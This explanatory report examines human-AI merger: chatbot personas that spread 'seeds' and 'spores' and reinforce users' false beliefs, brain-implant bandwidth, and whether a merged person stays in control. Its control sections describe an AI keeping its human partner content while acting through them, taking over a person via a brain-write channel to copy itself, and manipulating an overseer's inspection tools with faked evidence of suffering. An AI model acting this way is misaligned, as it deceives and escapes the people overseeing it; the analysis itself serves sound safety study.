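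So the rules that keep the ants in control also block the help they need most. People are in a better position, because we can agree to a result without understanding how it is achieved. A patient can accept an antifungal drug without knowing any chemistry, and can tell the doctor to stop. This would help with any problem that people could describe, such as a disease, but less with choices they had no concepts for.

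Conitzer also considers a future in which AI is smarter than us but people can still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He doubts this will happen, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. If the gap did become as wide as he fears, the best outcome for people might be like that of the ants with the galaxy-wide defence force, who are safe and comfortable but make no important decisions.

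### Pairs that already call themselves symbiotic

Some people already have close partnerships with chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a recurring pattern. A user, typically of OpenAI's GPT-4o, would report that an AI persona had "awakened" and start posting on its behalf, and the two would call themselves a "dyad". Such reports were rare before 2025 and surged in early April, shortly after an update to the model.

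Many dyads then began to spread the persona. They posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and made "spores", files for restoring a particular persona later or on another company's model. Others campaigned for AI rights. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, personas started a project of some kind in about 30 per cent of cases. Some users ended up posting almost nothing they had written themselves, and one said, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

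These pairs have much of what *Eigenism* recommends, including a long shared history and a persona that seems devoted to one person. Yet Lopez judges most of them parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Her method can't show how common the harm is, because her search would miss contented users who never post. Many of those affected also had a mental illness or used a lot of cannabis or psychedelics, so some might have had problems without a chatbot.

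A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that these users may believe they are helping sentient beings in need, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could easily be both, just as a small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is behaving as a good parent even though the cuckoo is a parasite. Unlike birds, people can knowingly make sacrifices for something they value. But if a user does so only because the persona has falsely claimed to be suffering, that consent doesn't count for much.

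The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* argues that the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people, so its kindness is weak evidence that the pattern is harmless.

How the pattern spreads matters more, as with the bacteria that live in amoebae. A pattern that lives in one long private relationship does better if its user stays well. One that spreads by getting people to post online can do more harm and still spread, and one that spreads by getting into the training data of future models depends on its user only until the upload is finished. If AIs pass the pattern directly to one another, nothing in the process favours sparing people. This gives some support to Hendrycks's preference for private bonds, but it doesn't support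 the idea that a chatbot's affection is evidence of safety.

The post also describes what would count against its theory. It predicts that distinct strains will develop for different routes. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Finding that the same personas commonly used several routes would also count against the theory.

### How to tell a mutualist from a parasite

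One user's experience shows why relationships with AI are hard to judge as simply good or bad. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* recounts how its author started using the companion app Replika in 2020 and for about two weeks mistakenly believed that the persona, Lucy, was conscious. Staying up too late prompted the author to ask how the software worked. Two months after they met, the company replaced the underlying model and Lucy's personality vanished. Attempts to rebuild her from the saved conversations failed. The author has since grieved for two more retired models, but still defends the human-AI dyad and credits another chatbot with making it possible to organise a long essay despite ADHD.

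Biologists compare how each partner does with and without the other. Researchers could do the same for the human partner of an AI by giving a persistent AI companion to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing the two halves a year later. They could measure sleep, work, time spent with other people, the accuracy of beliefs, and how well people did familiar tasks without help. Users' own ratings of the relationship would not be enough, because the AI's persona may have influenced those ratings.

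Taking chatbots away from people who already use them would be a poor substitute. Someone who suffers when a companion disappears may have lost something good for them, or may only have become dependent on it. Mohseni's distinction between the pre-AI baseline and the disagreement point applies here too, because losing the chatbot now can make a person worse off even if they would have been better off never starting to use it.

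To measure whether the AI side benefits, researchers must first decide who the partner is. It could be the persona, the pattern behind it, the model or the company, and what is good for one may be bad for another. A company earns money from a loyal customer but can still delete the persona that the customer loves. For patterns, success can mean being copied. Researchers could count how often users restart a persona, move it to another model or post its seeds (prompts meant to recreate it), without settling whether it feels anything. It would be most useful to know whether the personas that spread fastest also leave their users worse off. If they do, selection is favouring parasites, even if the average user is better off with a chatbot than without one.

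## How closely can brain implants and other interfaces join a person to an AI?

Brain implants can now turn a paralysed person's attempted speech into text at up to about half the speed of conversation, and the text can go straight to an AI agent. Implants send almost nothing back into the brain except simple sensations, so the person has to look at a screen to see what the agent did. Merger would need much more, because the person and the AI would have to think as one system. Elon Musk and others hope to achieve this with a faster link, but most of the evidence suggests that the person is what limits the speed.

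### From neuron to computer

Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close enough to a neuron can detect its spikes. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes Neuralink's N1 implant, which sits in the skull and has electrodes on flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. In Noland Arbaugh's operation, according to Vance, the threads went into the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, but his motor cortex still produces signals for moving his hands.

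A program called a decoder then infers what the person was trying to do. To train it, researchers ask the person to attempt movements or sentences chosen in advance, so they know which attempt each stretch of brain activity corresponds to. The decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which attempts, and ordinary software uses its output to move a cursor or print a word.

Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing system. The participant sees a keyboard that assigns each letter a finger and a position (up, down or curled). When the participant attempts the movement, electrodes pick up the brain activity, a decoder turns it into a letter, and a language model corrects the resulting text. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

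Speech implants generally record from the parts of the motor cortex that control the face and mouth, and they depend on the person trying to talk. So they mostly read the last stage of an intention, when the brain has already chosen a word and is sending instructions to the muscles.

### Why writing a thought is harder

Electrodes can also stimulate the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes implants that respond to abnormal brain activity in people with epilepsy and others that adjust their stimulation to the brain rhythms of people with Parkinson's disease. It also describes an experiment in which stimulation that produced sensations of touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

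Neuralink plans a device for blind people, Blindsight, that would stimulate the visual cortex to produce an image. Elon Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that the image would have low resolution at first. He hoped that 10,000 electrodes could eventually produce the equivalent of a million pixels or more by shaping the electric field between them.

Sight and touch are easier because the brain lays them out as maps. Neighbouring points on the skin or in the field of view correspond roughly to neighbouring points on the cortex, so an engineer who wants to produce a flash on the left has some idea where to apply current. Nobody has a comparable map for the belief that a bridge is unsafe. That belief depends on connections among huge numbers of neurons, and those connections differ from person to person, while an electrode excites whatever is near it.

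Training an interface to put ideas into the brain is also harder than training one to decode words from it. A person can teach a decoder a known word by attempting it a hundred times, but nobody can supply the pattern of activity that would represent a particular new idea in that person's brain. A decoder can also work with a rough signal, since it only has to pick the most likely word from a list and a language model can correct many of its mistakes.

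Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang considers an implant that copies the activity of one pianist's cortex into another person's. Years of practice have tuned that activity to the pianist's own hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting errors, and it would have to fit the second person's instead. Stimulation might well speed up learning by giving richer feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain. For now, written language is the best way to convey an AI's ideas to a person.

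### What patients can do with implants

The most impressive evidence that implants can read brain signals comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used an implant for speech and cursor control at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He kept a full-time job and produced almost two million words. When researchers gave him words to say, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of them right. In everyday use, only he knew what he had meant to say, so he rated the sentences himself and marked 92 per cent as at least mostly correct.

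*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* collects earlier speech records and typical speeds for people who don't need an implant. The table compares these with the home user's average speed and the finger-typing system's top speed.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 |
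| Implant, attempted speech in long-term home use | 56 |
| Implant, attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 |
| Implant, attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 |
| Natural conversation | 160 |

The finger-typing system is slow but gets only about 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Results in other languages are harder to compare. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who received two wireless implants in September 2026, one of them to read the signals behind Mandarin's tones. After more than a month of training, the system decoded about 80 characters a minute from her attempted speech with over 95 per cent accuracy. With silent speech, it decoded about 110 characters a minute with just over 90 per cent accuracy.

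Companies are catching up with the university groups. The implant maker Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used its device to talk with her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. Neuralink said in November that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the start of LINK, its pivotal trial, the kind used to support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far. According to Silverman, the company did not say how many people LINK will enrol or when it will finish, and the implant is still experimental.

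Neuralink has also connected an implant to an AI agent based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company. In October, Kenneth, a participant who has had ALS for seven years, started the agent by imagining saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. The agent took control of his computer and opened YouTube. He also phoned his wife for the first time in seven years, using a synthetic voice fed directly into the call. Neuralink engineers had moved into his home for 72 hours to build these features.

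The Chinese news report *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (凤凰网, 2026) explains why an agent makes such a difference. With a cursor, the user has to make dozens or hundreds of small movements and watch the screen throughout. An agent needs only one sentence and works out the steps itself, so the user can do far more with the same electrodes. This is a real gain for Kenneth, but his implant replaces the keyboard or voice that other people use to instruct Grok, and Grok remains as separate from him as it is from them.

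### Plans for healthy users

All these patients had lost speech or movement, so even a slow link was far better than what they had. A healthy person can speak 160 words a minute without surgery. Musk accepts that the first implants should go to people whose likely benefit justifies the risk, though he wants those patients to communicate faster than healthy people do ("while we're in there, why not?"). He also accepts that healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used the implants for years with minimal harm.

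Implants also carry risks after surgery. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* describes how some of Arbaugh's electrode threads pulled out of place and his speed fell. It recovered after Neuralink changed the decoding software. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* mentions hundreds of blind people with useless or failing eye implants that nobody will repair because the manufacturers went out of business. Anyone who merged with an AI through an implant would depend on the implant's maker in the same way, possibly for life.

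Many companies that hope to reach healthy users therefore want to avoid opening the skull. One of the best tests of this approach used Brain2Qwerty, a decoder developed at Meta. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 healthy volunteers briefly memorised sentences and typed them while researchers recorded their brain activity from outside the head. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the decoder got 32 per cent of characters wrong on average and 19 per cent for the best participants. With electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, it got 67 per cent wrong. EEG electrodes can fit into a headband, while conventional MEG needs a large scanner in a shielded room.

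Brain2Qwerty does use brain activity, not just the rhythm of the typing. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG recordings with artificial signals that kept only the timing structure. Accuracy, with rare and common letters weighted equally, fell from 34.9 per cent to 6.8 per cent, against 3.45 per cent for guessing. But the volunteers were moving their fingers, and the original error analysis suggests that the decoder relies on movement signals, so it is weak evidence that a headband could read silent thought.

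Conduit, the company that Bashkansky joined, is betting that a very large collection of non-invasive recordings will close that gap. Other companies are trying different physical signals. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes Subsense, which plans to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. All of these methods are still bets, and funding is weak evidence of how fast or accurate the devices will be.

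Altman's interest in merging has also reportedly led him to co-found a company, Merge Labs, which had reached a valuation of $850 million before it fully launched, Farahany (2025) writes in *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain*. Merge Labs was exploring gene therapy that would alter some brain cells so that an implanted ultrasound device could detect and influence their activity. This might let a device reach more of the brain than wires can, since each wire senses only the neurons close to it. But a healthy person would have to accept both an implant and a genetic change to their brain that may be hard to reverse.

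### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case for going beyond medicine is about bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry each second. Engineers measure information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In 2016, as Muskwiki's *merging with ai* quotes him, Musk said that people could merge with AI by improving the link between the cortex and its "digital extension", which already exists but "just has a bandwidth issue". He gave a fuller version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024:

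1. Phones and computers already act as an extra layer of a person's mind.
2. The link to that layer is very slow. Averaged over a whole day, a person communicates less than one bit a second.
3. An AI might communicate at terabits a second, so dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree", and even a benign AI would get bored.
4. Implants with many more electrodes could raise the human rate, perhaps to a million bits a second within five years.
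5. The faster link would bring people and AI into a closer symbiosis.

Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, brought the same idea to a wide audience in 2017 with *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay based partly on conversations with Musk and Neuralink's founding team. Urban treats speech and typing as slow ways to express thoughts that are much richer than the words.

The second step is true, and the third is at least plausible, leaving aside the claim about boredom. The fourth is the weakest. More electrodes will record more brain activity, but people will communicate a million bits a second only if their brains already form messages at about that speed. Musk himself sees some value in the delay, because compressing a thought into a few words can force a person to decide what matters in it.

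### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people take in, process and act on information. It counts only differences that matter to the task, which excludes how hard a typist hits a key, since that doesn't change the text. A skilled typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at roughly ten bits a second.

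People also process information slowly in tasks that need little movement, which suggests that slow fingers are not the problem. Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning one takes about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

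The senses deliver vastly more information than the brain uses to choose what to do. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million. People already have this extremely fast link into the brain, yet they still read slowly.

An implant can already send information out of the brain at close to the human limit for some tasks. According to ElonX, Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits a second with a cursor a little over four months after his operation in January 2024, when only 15 per cent of his electrodes were working. Zheng and Meister put the best performance in laboratory movement tasks at 10 to 12 bits a second. They suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with an enormous number of channels may be about as fast as making a phone call.

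Jiang offers an explanation for why such rich behaviour needs so few bits. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn involves dozens of muscles and constant correction by touch, but with practice, this requires no new decisions. Conversation works similarly, because a few words can call up a great deal that both speakers already know. A faster implant would send each decision to the computer sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily help the person make the next one any faster.

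### What a wide link could still add

Paradromics, which makes high-data-rate implants, answers Zheng and Meister in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. Its founder, Matt Angle, broadly accepts that human thought is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he puts the bottleneck in perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits a second. But decoding a slow message can require a lot of raw data, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread across many neurons. Jiang agrees, and expects richer recordings to make implants more accurate and reliable. This is a good reason to give patients more electrodes, but it doesn't support Musk's claim that people could communicate thousands of times faster.

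A stronger argument for Musk's position is that the figure of ten bits a second counts only what a person selects and acts on, and the brain contains far more information than that. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second. A high-bandwidth link could detect where someone's attention is, whether they have noticed an error, how tired they are and which action they are preparing, and an AI could use all of this without waiting for an instruction. Jiang also points out that the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans. The size of any such stream is still unknown.

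Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when she looks at a graph her agent has made and feels vaguely confused by the labels. Every ten seconds, a model converts her brain activity into a written request, in this case for a clearer legend, and sends it without asking for her approval. She expects that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take in the encoded brain activity directly, without converting it to text first.

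That could save a lot of time, but the model would write much of the request by filling in what Bashkansky tends to say. The brain also holds words a person considers and rejects, and movements they prepare and then cancel. Jiang argues that decoded activity becomes something a person has said only when they recognise and approve it, and people do this at human speed. If she checks every request, she is back near the old limit. If she doesn't, the AI gets very good at guessing what she wants, but her own thinking gets no faster.

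### Reading a page and writing one

Language models can write much faster than people can read. At about 240 words a minute, an adult needs roughly two minutes to read a 500-word page. Models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English, so the page is about 670 tokens long. Speeds vary a lot between models, but one that produces 100 tokens a second would write the page in about seven seconds. While the person reads one page, the model can write nearly 19, and a hundred copies of it can write nearly 1,900.

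An implant that delivered the page straight to the brain would barely shorten the two minutes it takes to read. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the text contains about 2,500 bits, which the optic nerve could in principle carry in 25 millionths of a second. Almost all of the two minutes is spent moving through the text and understanding it. People can train themselves to go somewhat faster, and Musk says he usually listens to recordings at 1.5 times normal speed, but nobody follows them at a thousand times normal speed.

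The person could instead keep up by reading a 25-word summary of each of the 19 pages. This would take about two minutes, but the model would have selected what to leave out.

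## Would a merged person remain in control of the machine part?

A merged person would stay in control only if the machine part already had goals that led it to accept that control. Merger therefore can't replace alignment, though it might give people a better view of what an aligned AI was doing for them. To see why, suppose engineers have overcome the limits on speed and an implant can carry whole ideas in both directions. Sutskever gives the best argument for using such an implant, though he dislikes the prospect.

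### Becoming part AI

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever considers the long run, starting from a world in which the first very powerful AIs care about sentient life and everyone has a high income. He doubts that any political arrangement could preserve this, because governments work for a while and then stop working. One answer would be to give every person an AI that does their bidding. It would earn money for its owner, advocate for their needs in politics and perhaps send them a report, to which the owner would reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever calls this "a precarious place to be in", because the owner no longer takes part in anything.

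His alternative is that people become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". The person would understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He says twice that he doesn't like this solution, but thinks it is the answer to the problem of long-run stability.

An owner who only reads an AI's reports can't tell what the AI has left out, and will slowly lose the knowledge needed to ask. Shared understanding would fix that, but it wouldn't guarantee control. A minority shareholder can understand a company's accounts perfectly and still lose every vote. Similarly, if the AI part of a merged person reached its conclusions first and acted on them, the person would know exactly what was happening but might be unable to stop it.

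Some of an AI's ideas might be too large or too strange for a human brain to hold. The interface would then have to either shorten them, so that the person again receives only a brief report, or enlarge the brain, which would change the person.

The merger Sutskever describes is meant to keep people involved in a world where alignment has already gone well, so it doesn't support the hope that merging could make a badly aligned AI safe.

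### Can an AI be part of oneself?

Some philosophers hold that the mind extends beyond the skull. If someone with a poor memory keeps every address in a notebook and relies on it without question, the notebook serves as their memory, so it is arguably part of their mind. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, apply this view to AI. They argue that AI already shapes what people notice and how they frame their choices, often before any conscious thought. They conclude that the person and the AI should regulate each other, and that it no longer makes sense to treat safety as a matter of constraining an outside agent. People would keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI would find patterns and combine information quickly.

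Musk expects that when a person's AI solves a problem, the person will feel that they solved it themselves. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 survey of arguments for and against by the pseudonymous writer niplav, quotes Tim Urban's account of this view. People similarly say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is, although hunger comes from older parts of the brain than those that do most of our thinking. Urban kept imagining a voice in his head until he realized that "the AI would be me" one night.

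Feeling that the machine was part of oneself would not show who was in control. A notebook can become part of someone without becoming a rival because it has no goals, but an AI might have its own. niplav objects that the limbic system is also a poor model for an AI, because it is not a more intelligent optimiser whose goals differ from those of the rest of the brain. Gutoreva and colleagues describe the importance of source monitoring, keeping track of where a belief came from so that one can discount bad sources. The feeling could even do harm, because someone who experienced the AI's conclusions as their own thoughts could no longer do this.

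Patel offered Sutskever a more helpful comparison. He said the brainstem gives simple directives, such as to mate with somebody successful, but can't work out what success means in a modern society. The cortex works that out and still pursues the directive. If a simple part of the brain can direct a much cleverer one, perhaps a person could direct a superintelligence.

This is the best reason I know to think that the slower part of a merged mind could stay in charge. 

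Sutskever agreed that evolution had managed something like this, but called it "really mysterious". He can see how genes might link a reward to a smell, but not how they make people care about their social standing, which the brain needs a lot of processing even to detect. He once considered whether evolution had marked a fixed spot in the cortex, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. So the brain shows that such steering is possible, but not how engineers could build it. Evolution also shaped the two parts together, whereas a merger would join a person to an AI that already had whatever goals its training had produced.

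Gutoreva and colleagues propose measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by how much the decisions of one reveal about those of the other. That measure would be the same whether the person led or followed. They also propose checking how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which comes closer to measuring control.

### If the machine part has other goals

Being inside someone's head doesn't make a thing friendly, as any brain tumour shows. niplav considers several things that "merging" might mean and finds the same difficulty in most of them:

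- The person could supply the values. The AI would present possible outcomes, the person would signal how good each one was, and the AI would look for ways to reach the best. But the brain may not hold a clear set of final values, separate from habits and plans, for an AI to read.
- The person could have the power to override the AI's actions. An AI with different goals would then have a strong reason to remove that power.
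- The person could replace part of the AI, such as the part that makes long-term plans, and leave only short-term tasks to the machine.

An AI trying to escape its human partner's control might do better to leave them content and convinced that they were making the decisions than to harm them. It could then act through the person, who would have a bank account, a vote and a legal right to do things that the law forbids to machines.

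If the AI is already aligned, on the other hand, merging adds little safety. The best reply is that real AIs may be only partly aligned, and a close link could help people improve them. A person with a fast interface might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and catch a bad plan early, or give the AI much more information about what people value.

niplav gives these possibilities some weight but thinks the advantage would be temporary. Someone at a keyboard can already do nearly everything that an overseer with an implant could do, only more slowly. If an implant makes the overseer twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Even so, collecting the arguments led niplav to raise an earlier estimate of the value of this research by a factor of about 1.5, while still preferring other work on alignment.

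The survey mostly assumes the view of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI tries to achieve as much of its goal as possible. An AI with modest aims would have less reason to get rid of a human partner. But whether its aims are modest depends on its training, and connecting it to a brain would not change that.

### Cyborgism

People could avoid a conflict of goals by joining with AI that has no goals. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 forum post, proposed this to speed up alignment research before anyone built dangerous AI agents. Researchers would not need surgery. They would work closely with base models, language models trained only to predict text and not yet turned into assistants.

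A base model can continue any document plausibly, but it drifts from the point and has no lasting purpose. Most developers try to fix these faults. *Cyborgism* treats them as strengths, because a model without a purpose can follow any line of thought, and the person can provide the purpose. In a cyborg of this kind, "the human is the only one steering".

The main example is Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The user asks the model for several continuations, discards those that go wrong and continues from the best one. With practice, users learn to predict the model's behavior. The post also imagines tuning a model to one person and feeding it signals from that person's brain, until it works like a "neocortex prosthesis".

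This is a clearer account of control than most writing on merger offers, but it has a gap, because Loom users can choose only among the branches the model produces. That hardly matters if the model has no goals, but a model with preferences could determine much of the result through which branches it produced.

*Cyborgism* also acknowledges that much of the evidence for its method is anecdotal, and that tools that help alignment researchers would also help people trying to make AI more powerful. A deeper problem is that more useful systems tend to be more independent. Designers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and the way people aim it, but they can't predict every gust of wind, so beyond a certain point the missile has to steer itself. Researchers who use Loom also leave a record of which branches they chose, and that record is ideal material for training an AI to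 choose without them.

*The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working this way, warns that a person with a goal-free model might be considerably less productive than an AI agent, because the person becomes the bottleneck. Developers have mostly chosen agents, and Neuralink connected one to Kenneth's implant.

### Cyborg values

The joined system might also have goals that neither the person nor the AI had before. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, two researchers on AI risk, raised this possibility in a 2015 survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI. They thought the outcome would depend largely on the method. A person might keep their original values if an artificial extension worked like the brain and grew into it gradually, but connecting the brain to programs very unlike it might change how the brain worked. Even smaller differences could conceivably lead to "cyborg values", a term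 from a 2003 paper by Kevin Warwick.

Competition could push values further in this direction. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over one skill after another to modules that have no experiences, until nobody is left who experiences anything. People who refused the modules would fall behind.

Being glad of a merger afterwards would not show that a person had remained in control. The person judging would be the changed one, and an AI that had altered their values for its own purposes could make them just as glad. This weakens one possible defence of merger, which is that parenthood, education and religious conversion also change what people want, and most people who go through them are glad afterwards.

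A safer merger would be slow and reversible. People could disconnect for a month each year and judge whether they still approved of what they had been doing. They might no longer understand their own reasons, and some would depend on the machine too much to go a month without it, but this test would still be better than asking them only while they were connected.

### A channel that writes to the brain

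An AI that can put ideas into a brain can put in false or manipulative ones. niplav suggests that people have some natural resistance to manipulation through speech, because their ancestors faced it from other people. The brain has had no comparable preparation for an attack on its neurons. An AI with direct access to the brain might take control of its human partner and use that person to start copies of itself on other computers.

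Engineers could prevent this particular attack by building an interface that reads from the brain but can't write to it. The AI would still learn more about human psychology, and the person couldn't receive the AI's understanding through the interface, which was the purpose of Sutskever's proposal. Limiting the AI to a few signals in a few regions would be a compromise, but niplav doubts it would be fully safe, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into separate modules.

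A person with a read-only implant would still have to learn what the AI was thinking in some other way, such as through a screen, which the AI could also abuse. niplav imagines an AI that knows which tools its overseer uses to inspect it. It might change its own workings so that the tools showed something designed to sway the overseer, such as apparent evidence that it was suffering.

Defenders of merger can fairly point out that people already accept powerful influences on their brains, including drugs and advertising. But doctors and regulators can test a drug because its effects are much the same from one week to the next, while a channel that carries new ideas into the brain could have a different effect every minute. Engineers could record everything the channel delivered for outsiders to check later, but nobody can yet tell from a pattern of stimulation what belief it would produce.

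Direct evidence is lacking because the technology barely exists and experiments would raise serious ethical problems. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an attempt to simulate the joining of human and AI using the inner workings of a language model. Such a simulation can help designers think about the risks, but it can't show how a real brain would respond.

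### Would rivals drop the human part?

Even if the machine part were loyal and the channel secure, merged people would have to compete with AIs that had no human part. The AI limits what the pair can do while AI is weaker than people, but niplav argues that the person becomes the limit once AI is stronger, because people think more slowly and the AI has to translate its ideas into human concepts. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hugo de Garis argued more bluntly that the biological part of such a hybrid would be insignificant next to the electronic part. Even Ray Kurzweil, who supports enhancement, thought it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of additional decades.

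*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, divides this process into stages. Each field of work moves through them at its own pace, and some may skip the middle stage or never reach the last. A commenter suggested telling the stages apart by asking how one would best spend $1,000 on a task.

| Period | Who does best | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | People, perhaps with a little help from AI | Nearly all on human labour |
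| Cyborg | Teams of people and AI, which beat either alone | Some on each |
| AI | AI, with people adding little or getting in the way | All on AI |

The post argues that even a brief cyborg period could be decisive, because human-AI teams will then have more power than people ever had alone, and because people may make the key decisions about releasing advanced AI in that time. On this view, close coupling is a way to use a short opportunity well. It would work permanently only if people kept contributing something, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether they do.

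#### Chess

Chess had an early period in which humans and computers competed as teams. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs with three computers won a tournament that allowed any amount of computer help. They beat teams that included strong grandmasters, so skill at working with computers evidently mattered more than skill at chess.

The advantage of such teams over computers alone is less clear, because even in the teams' best years it depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a chess program from 2013 to judge 850 performances by teams between 2005 and 2008, and 849 by computers playing without people. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the players chose the move the program rated best, but slightly less than half of the top places when they were ranked by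 the average size of mistakes.

People continued to contribute for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win. In one game, computers of the time favoured a line that left him a pawn ahead, but he saw that his opponent could then block the position and draw. He found another move, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to detect.

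Programs based on neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with 12 more. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

The many draws may mean that the players are close to perfect, in which case neither a human nor a machine could add much. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* points out that a team can never be weaker than its computer, since the person can always play the move it suggests. But a person who always does so contributes nothing. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people might remain useful for longer in work where the aim is open to dispute.

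#### Experiments with teams

A broader analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in 2024 combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights that teams did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

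Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and trailed the better partner, by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the better partner. Teams did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

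People seem to be bad at knowing when to defer to AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists did not measurably improve when they used a highly capable AI tool. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information, so they counted it twice.

The design of the experiments may explain some of this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants in any condition learned whether their answers were right. Results were somewhat better where people had this feedback. The difference was clearest when the AI also gave explanations: teams without feedback scored 0.31 below the better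 partner, while teams with it scored about 0.3 above, though the second figure is uncertain. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

The most encouraging result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, so the pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more, even though they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

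In a second set of data, people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not talk to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This is worrying for an interface that delivers an AI's conclusions as if they were the person's own thoughts, because it might work more like one-way advice than like a conversation.

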